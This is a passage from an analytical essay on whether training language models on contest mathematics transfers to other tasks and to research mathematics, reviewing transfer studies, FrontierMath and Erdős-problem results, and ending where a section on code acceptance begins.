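In 2025, Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other tasks. Because the models differed in size, family and training data, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained.

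They assembled about 47,000 mathematical problems and trained three copies of the model on them. The first learned by supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, in which a larger Qwen model reasoned at length before answering. The second learned from that model's shorter solutions, and the third learned by reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the original model and two of the copies.

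| Test | What it covers | Before training | Fine-tuning on long solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
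| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copies trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuning had similar AIME scores but differed much more on other tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score by 11 points and barely changed instruction following, while fine-tuning lowered programming by 8 points and instruction following by 27. The copy trained on shorter solutions did poorly in both mathematics and instruction following, reaching only 16.0 on AIME 2024 and falling to 41.4 on IFEval.

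The researchers think this happens because fine-tuning changes far more of the model's behaviour than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model produced itself, whereas fine-tuning shifts every word towards another model's style. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability. On the IFEval prompts, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on shorter solutions. In one example, the prompt requested a resignation email. The fine-tuned model's response went back and forth over what the request meant and repeated itself at length, while the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the email.

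Some of the lost points probably reflect the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test like HaluEval, which asks whether a statement is factual or invented, so a model that scores 2.3% must usually be failing to give an answer that the grading program can read. That is a real fault for a user, but it doesn't mean that training on mathematics erased what the model knew.

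### Checking the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number. For each group of tests, they calculate the average relative gain,

ΔR = average of (new score − old score) / old score,

and then divide the gain on the other tests by the gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(mathematics).

An index of 100 means the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means they fell. The researchers calculate one index for the four other reasoning tests (GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA) and another for the four tests that need little reasoning.

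On other reasoning tasks, the researchers report an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for fine-tuning on long solutions, but their own scores give 83.9 and 85.7. The 68.6 looks like a copying error, because it is also the fine-tuned model's ACPBench score. The same table lists the reinforcement learning average on these four tests as 60.0, but the individual scores of 57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2 average 51.0. With the arithmetic corrected, fine-tuning has a slightly higher index than reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

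The bigger problem is the use of relative gains. A rise from 10 to 20 counts as 100%, while a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 20%, so the tests on which the model started worst dominate the average. For reinforcement learning, the relative gains are:

- GPQA Diamond: (57.7 − 42.6) / 42.6 = 0.35
- LiveCodeBench: (40.6 − 29.7) / 29.7 = 0.37
- ACPBench: (65.4 − 10.7) / 10.7 = 5.11
- HeadQA: (40.2 − 37.6) / 37.6 = 0.07

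The relative gains on the four tests average 1.48, compared with 1.76 in mathematics. The index is the first average as a percentage of the second, or about 84. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the total gain on the four tests. Without it, the average falls to 0.26 and the index to 15. For fine-tuning on long solutions, leaving out ACPBench lowers the index from 86 to just below zero.

The starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench is doubtful. The researchers used only the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, and blind guessing would score higher than that even with nine options per question. An older Qwen base model half the size scored 26.8%, and every trained version of Qwen3-14B in the study scored between 64% and 86%, whatever its training. Most likely, the untrained model often failed to answer in the required form, as Yi-34B-Chat did on GPQA Diamond, and almost any further training would have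 fixed this. If it had started at 26.8%, like the older model, the index for reinforcement learning would have been about 32.

Low starting scores also distort the denominator. The model began at 13.0 and 9.3 on the two AIME papers, which makes its relative gain in mathematics very large and lowers the index. Neither 15 nor 80 is therefore the true rate of transfer. In percentage points, reinforcement learning added an average of 26 points on the four mathematics tests and 9.5 on the three reasoning tests other than ACPBench, a little over a third as much. Fine-tuning on long solutions added about 22 points in mathematics and 1 point on the same three reasoning tests.

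Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when a model learns little mathematics. The copy trained on shorter solutions has an index of 741.5, by far the highest of the three, because its mathematics barely improved while its ACPBench score rose sharply, as the others' did. On the tests that need little reasoning, the index for reinforcement learning is 29.3, but it falls to 4.6 without CoQA, where the model again started very low, at 10.0. Reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved these abilities more than it improved them.

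### How much of the difference is due to the method?

Huan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training method, and their audit seems to support this on tests that need little reasoning. On those tests, the index was negative for all nine fine-tuned models for which they report one, and positive for five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning. The pattern is weaker on other reasoning tests, where two of the six reinforcement-learning models had a lower index than most of the fine-tuned ones.

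The models in the audit also had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests and so had more of that ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models began as base models. OpenThinker2-7B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The index counts the first as a failure and the second as a success, although they ended with nearly the same score for following instructions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes the related criticism that this kind of research often measures whether a model keeps its old abilities and not whether it gains new ones.

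The controlled experiment avoids this problem because every copy started from the same model. But the copies trained on different amounts of material. Reinforcement learning ran for 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.1 million attempts in total. Fine-tuning used at most about 70,000 worked solutions, counting repeats.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, and compared it with copies fine-tuned on different sets of solutions to the same problems. The copy fine-tuned on one correct solution per problem did worse than the reinforcement learning model on 12 tests outside mathematics. A copy fine-tuned on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement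 learning had produced, did almost as well as that model. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning, made the results about equal. The researchers suggest that a wrong solution can still contain useful steps.

The source of the solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the copy already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from a stronger model. So fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a narrow model, but the most successful mix required doing the reinforcement learning first.

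Low starting scores affect this study too. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the 12 outside tests from 33.8 to 43.8, a larger gain than the 8 points it added in mathematics. Nearly 6 of those 10 points came from two tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, where scores rose from about 10 to over 40. Some of the fine-tuned copies scored about 1 on MMLU-Pro, which can hardly reflect what they knew.

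*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives a cleaner estimate of the improvement that is not due to answer format. The researchers trained a small model to produce mathematical counterexamples, then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 83% to 88%, and fine-tuning alone did not improve it.

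The choice of model can matter as much as the training method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the problems that Huan's team had collected. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Fine-tuning on solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, while Qwen kept some gains and beat the reinforcement-learning versions on GPQA Diamond. The researchers think Qwen was better suited to learning from a related model. Gemma had also already been instruction-tuned, so it probably had fewer easy gains left.

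### Five ways to teach mathematics

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of training, using some models published by other groups and some they trained themselves. The table gives one comparison for each kind, counted from the paper's scores.

| Training | Comparison | General reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
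| Further pre-training on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath with DeepSeek-Coder | Better on 6 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on science and engineering questions | MAmmoTH2 with Mistral-7B | Better on 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions | Mistral-7B with and without them | Worse on 6 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions | LIMO with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Better on 6 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B before and after | Better on 3 of 4, level on 1 |

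The results vary within each kind of training. A second model given further pre-training on mathematics improved on only four of the eight tests. Reinforcement learning, preceded by some fine-tuning, raised another model's score on GPQA Diamond from 44.4 to 65.2 but lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 64.0 to 50.6.

The success of long solutions is the most surprising result, because LIMO learned from just 817 mathematics examples, yet its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 26.4 to 44.5. To test whether length was responsible, Zhou and colleagues took the problems used to train a similar model, had GPT-4o shorten the solutions, and trained a new copy on the short versions. The new copy did worse than the original model on five of the six general tests.

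LIMO seems to have learned to reason for longer, and to do so on every subject. Its answers to LogiQA, a test of logical reading, grew from about 414 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 2,300, and its answers on GPQA Diamond became nine times as long. This transfer is useful, but much of it consists of using more compute to answer each question. Leading models already reason at length, so they can't gain from learning to do so.

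These results agree with those of Huan's team better than they seem to. Zhou's team did not include instruction following in its comparison, and fine-tuning on long solutions did some of its worst damage there. Both teams tested LIMO and the model it came from on GPQA Diamond. Zhou's team found that LIMO gained 5 points, from 50.0 to 55.1, while Huan's team found a gain of 22 points, from 40.4 to 62.3. Since the models were the same, test settings alone changed the apparent transfer fourfold.

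Zhou's team also fine-tuned a model on three popular datasets covering programming, general reasoning and general knowledge. None of them produced broad improvement either, so this limitation was not unique to mathematics.

### Methods carry over better than topics

How far practice carries over may depend on whether the new task calls for the same methods. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested this within mathematics, using 2,000 probability and combinatorics problems written by a language model. Half were suited to double counting (counting the same collection in two ways) and half to invariants (finding a quantity that stays the same while others change).

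Researchers fine-tuned five small models on one type of problem at a time. To test a model on combinatorics problems that use invariants, for example, they compared training on probability problems that use invariants with training on combinatorics problems that use double counting. Each type of problem was the target in turn, so that one unusually good training set couldn't decide the result. Training on the same method as the target beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 points. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Training on the same method gave better results for all 40 pairings of a model with a target, even though problems that shared a topic were worded more alike.

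Four of the five models started close to zero, so part of their improvement may again come from learning the format. But both kinds of training would have taught the format, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than the total gain. Qwen3-4B, which started between 28% and 45% in the first experiment, gained 10 points from practice with the same method and lost 6 from practice on the same topic. All the models learned by fine-tuning on a few hundred artificial problems, and reinforcement learning could produce different results.

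Cheng and colleagues have a theory of reinforcement learning that points the same way. They treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Let S be the strategies that training rewards most on similar problems, and M the strategies that work on a new problem. Under simplifying assumptions, the chance that the trained model picks a working strategy is

P₀(S and M) / P₀(S),

where P₀ is the probability that the original model would choose a strategy in the set. Suppose the original model uses strategies A, B and C on a programming problem 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and that mathematics training favours A and B. If only B works, the chance of success rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore improve one task and ruin another.

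Their measurements fit the theory loosely. On 240 questions, training reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts, so training did more than narrow the choice among familiar strategies.

Olympiad problems repeatedly use techniques such as invariants, double counting and the pigeonhole principle. Practice on old papers should therefore help a lot with next year's paper, but less with work that needs other methods. This fits Sutskever's doubts about the student with 10,000 hours of contest practice, though none of these experiments trained a model for anywhere near that long.

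### Transfer between subjects

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, including mathematics and logic. They then tested each copy on all four subjects. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives gains in percentage points.

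| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on mathematics improved performance in every subject tested, but far less than training on the subject itself did. It also improved science scores less than training on logic or puzzles did. Even the science gain from mathematics is doubtful, because the model's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

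More surprisingly, the first column shows that logic training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Yang and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the model to a lot of mathematics, so any reinforcement learning could bring it out. Wu's team found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 as well as Qwen2.5, so a rise on MATH-500 after training on an unrelated subject may also be partly recall.

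Other reinforcement learning experiments also found uneven transfer, with conflicting results for programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse, whereas Huan's model gained 11 points on LiveCodeBench. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained models to pick the correct answer from several candidates. Practice on mathematics answers made the models better at choosing programs, but practice on programs did little to help them choose mathematics answers.

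Open-ended work, such as writing or giving advice, has no answer key. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewards based on checking a final answer improved performance on open-ended tasks much less, and their effect levelled off whatever prompts the researchers used. A laboratory that wants better writing therefore can't expect to get it from training on contest problems.

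### From small models to the frontier

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most had no training beyond pre-training. Much of their improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly, reason for longer, or use knowledge they already had. A leading commercial model has already learned to do all of this, so another 10,000 contest problems would probably improve its other abilities less than the first 10,000 improved Qwen's. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers some support for this. In its experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, training on other subjects reliably raised scores on easier tests but raised them little or not at all on hard ones such as AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI.

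The small models are a better guide to whether mathematics crowds out other abilities. Large laboratories train on many subjects, and the experiments suggest that this avoids most of the harm. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics, science and logic together, and compared it with copies trained on a single subject. The combined copy did slightly worse in mathematics than the mathematics copy (80.4% against 82.8%), but better than the other copies in science (40.0% against 38.3%) and logic (95.4% against 88.1%). The 32-billion-parameter experiments also showed no strong sign that subjects interfered with one another when the model learned them together. Training on one subject after another was riskier. A model that learned science and then mathematics fell from 38.3% to 25.4% in science.

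However, mixed training makes transfer harder for outsiders to detect. If a laboratory trains a model on mathematics, programming and office work, the scores for all three will rise together even if no skill transfers between them. OpenAI's strong results at the IOI and ICPC programming contests are consistent with both transfer from mathematics and direct practice on programming. An AIME score can therefore be a good predictor of a model's other abilities even if training on mathematics didn't improve them, as long as the developer keeps training the model on those abilities too.

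To measure transfer in frontier models, a laboratory would have to train two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes contest mathematics, then compare them on unrelated work. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the models nor the training data. A laboratory could run the experiment at a smaller scale than a full release, and it would have a commercial reason to, since it would learn whether contest problems are worth buying for anything besides contest scores.

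## Did success at contest problems lead to success at research mathematics?

Contestants know that every problem has a solution and that a good student can find it within a few hours, but research mathematicians have no such assurance. A conjecture may be false, its proof may need a theory that nobody has developed yet, and in rare cases the standard axioms can't settle it. Mathematicians also have to decide what to work on. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving it. A model could therefore apply its contest skills to research and still be unable to do much of the job.

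### Good at numbers, bad at proofs

In early 2025, a model's high score on one kind of hard mathematics test was weak evidence of how it would do on another. OpenAI had announced that its model o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, and Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician at Epoch AI, expected a model that good to win an olympiad gold easily. OpenAI then released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that it scored 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could run Python programs.

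*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad silver medallist, describes its writer's tests of o3-mini on contest problems that require proofs. As far as the writer knows, the model couldn't solve any recent olympiad problem. On a monthly Hungarian school competition, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader would. In many attempts, it never solved a problem about whether a grasshopper can land on every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every possible length exactly once. Five Hungarian eighth- and ninth-graders had solved that problem.

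The writer mainly blames the form of the answers. FrontierMath accepts only a number or another expression that a program can check. AIME has the same restriction, and o3-mini also did very well on it. The writer had helped select problems for such contests and found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones. A mathematician who contributed problems to FrontierMath replied that some of them are much easier to guess than others.

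Test conditions also contributed. Epoch AI measured only 11% for the public version of o3-mini. Glazer said that OpenAI's high-scoring run used extremely long reasoning, during which the model was good at catching its own errors, and that the public could not get the same performance. The essay therefore compares a score from one set-up with an impression of another.

Both tests differed from research mathematics, but mathematicians publish proofs, so a model that couldn't write them was not close to doing a mathematician's work. Models soon overcame this weakness, as the olympiad results of July 2025 showed.

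### FrontierMath in 14 months

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. According to systems-analysis.ru, the current version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the hardest. Only 12 are public, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of the others. The contributor who replied to the essay thought OpenAI was probably working towards the benchmark, at least indirectly. He also presumed that the exclusive deal kept Epoch AI from publishing problems once every leading model could solve them, which would have let outsiders judge how hard they were.

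When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology site QbitAI. That score matches 40 correct answers on the tier's 41 private problems. Astra then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

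The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors may have lowered the early scores, as faulty tests did on SWE-bench Verified, but they explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and the best model scored 5%.

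Repeated attempts don't explain it either. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs by GPT-5 and other models. It estimated that the models together would probably solve less than 70% of the benchmark as it then stood, however many times they were run.

OpenAI's access is harder to dismiss, because the company could have trained its models on similar problems. Even if the score of 97.6% is sound, it does not show whether a model can answer a question that nobody has answered. Testing models on open problems also avoids the concern about access, because developers cannot have seen answers that nobody has found.

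### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website, and AI companies have used them to show off their models. In an early case, in October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. As The Decoder explains in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

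Later claims held up better, but Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost, or how much people helped. The problems on Bloom's site also vary enormously, and Bloom says that many of those AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight modifications of well-known techniques.

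For the new benchmark, Bloom chose the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. If a person solved any of them, the result would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The 68 conjectures are about a tenth of the problems still open on his site in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. It gets one attempt, $300 of computation and 72 hours. It works without internet access or human help but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

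Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch AI metered its spending at Sol's lower prices, and most of its failed attempts used nearly twice the intended budget. Epoch AI corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

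| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of products of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
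| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a smaller one | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved both problems again every time Epoch AI retried them, which suggests that its two successes in the original run were not luck. However, all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed, and more attempts helped with only a few problems.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably Erdős's oldest open problem. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, with N = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Mathematicians had found sets with N as low as about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by using matrices with determinants close to zero to construct sets in which N is an arbitrarily small fraction of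 2ⁿ. Bloom then expressed the argument more naturally in terms of lattices.

The same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in the same month and 3% here. The 3% can't be read like an exam score, because no person had solved any of the 68 conjectures and Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty. The Lean requirement also lowers the score. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary language, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Astra may have found arguments that it couldn't formalise for $300.

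The score also became outdated quickly. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

### From the olympiad to unpublished lemmas

Google DeepMind took a fairly direct route from contests to research. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think won the company's 2025 olympiad gold, and its research agent, Aletheia, uses Deep Think. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the agent repeatedly writes, checks and corrects a proof until it reaches a conclusion it rates as reliable. This loop resembles the pipelines that others built for olympiad problems. Aletheia can also use outside programs to check calculations and, unlike olympiad contestants, search the web for earlier theorems.

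*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 Erdős problems, or about 0.6%. Aletheia also produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. The rate on Erdős problems is low partly because DeepMind tried hundreds of problems of very uneven difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar sweep by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements, about 2.5%. Some of the nine were only parts or variants of a problem, and the agent unambiguously settled just four problems.

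First Proof tests models on research questions with known answers. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current work. They had a short proof of each but had never published it. Experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

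These results took some time to settle. Scientific American reported that experts began questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 referees review 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. At least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. The referees could pass a flawed proof subject to revisions, as a journal would, so their standard was more lenient than Lean's.

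The lemmas in First Proof require specialist knowledge that no olympiad covers, but like olympiad problems they have short proofs that someone has already found. Systems solved half or more of them at a time when Aletheia was solving fewer than one in a hundred open problems. Specialist subject matter was evidently less of an obstacle than not knowing whether a manageable proof existed. Some of the gap must also come from difficulty, because problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades are likely to be harder than lemmas that someone proved recently.

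### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results in many areas of mathematics. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to published results. OpenAI didn't publish the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 were.

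On average, each result took the equivalent of only three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* cites a company spokesperson as saying that nearly all of the results came from one agent given one prompt, though some needed several attempts. OpenAI had used far more computation a month earlier, when about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

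Checking is far from complete. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. It revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

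Mathematicians who read the papers disagreed about their value. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the papers began a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

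Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. In August OpenAI had published ten results from Astra, all with Lean proofs, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation.

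Bloom's 68 problems offer a partial check on the October release, because he chose them for their importance before OpenAI published its answers. By 1 September Astra had solved five of them in Epoch AI's attempts. By the end of October the number solved, counting all sources, was 17, a quarter of the set, and Epoch AI links to OpenAI's Lean proofs for many of the 17. The October release therefore can't consist only of obscure questions that nobody had bothered to answer.

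Some later claims are harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a second-hand account of Financial Times reporting, reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with Claude. The article cites a Russian newspaper for the claim that researchers have verified the proof, which is weak evidence for what would be one of the most important results in mathematics.

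### Early sign or separate training?

The olympiad medals were a useful early sign of success at research mathematics. Language models first wrote proofs of gold-medal standard in July 2025. Seven months later they were proving unpublished lemmas, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the subject of numerous papers. Bloom calls this disproof and two other AI solutions a watershed.

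This sequence doesn't show that contest training caused the later success. The laboratories kept training their models and haven't disclosed how much of the new training material was research mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company evaluates its models on open research problems during development, so it was at least measuring research progress directly. Aletheia is better evidence that contest ability carried over to research, since DeepMind's published account emphasises a checking loop and a search engine added to Deep Think. But DeepMind could also have trained the underlying model further after the olympiad.

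Combinatorics and number theory, Erdős's favourite subjects, are two of the olympiad's four main subjects, so his problems are about as close to contest mathematics as research gets. Solutions that slightly modify a known technique also suit a model trained on many techniques, which fits Goudarzi and colleagues' finding that training carries over more by method than by topic. Contest training may explain much of the first AI success on obscure Erdős problems. It is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's October results, which include work in many fields that no school contest covers.

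Contest scores were a poor guide to a model's research ability. Claude Fable 5 solved the entire 2026 olympiad paper but none of Bloom's problems on Epoch AI's budget. In July, the same model had reportedly helped Alpöge find a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, though how much help he gave it isn't public. A model with a perfect olympiad score can therefore do well or badly at research, depending on the problem, the budget and the person using it.

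The most plausible explanation is that research required learning to write and check proofs, which the olympiad tests, and that the laboratories then added a lot of other training and computation. The evidence for this added training and computation is indirect, and only the laboratories could confirm it.

Open problems have also become headline benchmarks. Training on thousands of similar problems can inflate an AIME score, but a laboratory that targets an open problem and solves it has produced new mathematics. Greg Burnham made this point on Epoch AI's podcast about its own collection of unsolved problems. He said that a mathematician wants each one solved, so a solution is worth having even if the success doesn't generalise. The choice of problems and the silence about failures can still mislead. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed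 a statement arguing that AI companies harm the field by treating its problems as benchmarks.

None of these tests measures the ability to choose a good question. Burnham said on the podcast that AI systems weren't very good at finding problems for Epoch AI's collection, although its requirements are unusual. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the October release. They think those questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked.

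## Do higher scores go with more useful work?

Models can score well on a test and still disappoint the people who use them, and targeting is only one possible reason. Sutskever's explanation is that a laboratory may have prepared so thoroughly that the score overstates even the narrow ability being tested. The test may also leave out skills that real work requires, such as following a firm's conventions or finding out what a client wants. The model may be too unreliable to save much time. Or it may already be useful, but firms have been slow to adopt it or reorganise their work around it.

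How much time an unreliable model saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, a model gets it right 80% of the time, and the person has to check every result and redo the failures. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average time is 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, less than half the original. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, so the person would be faster without the model, even though its score is still 80%.

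A held-out test of the same kind would expose targeting, but it would leave out whatever the original test left out. Slow adoption can't explain poor results among people who already use the model. Most studies of usefulness can rule out one or two of these causes, but few can isolate targeting.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

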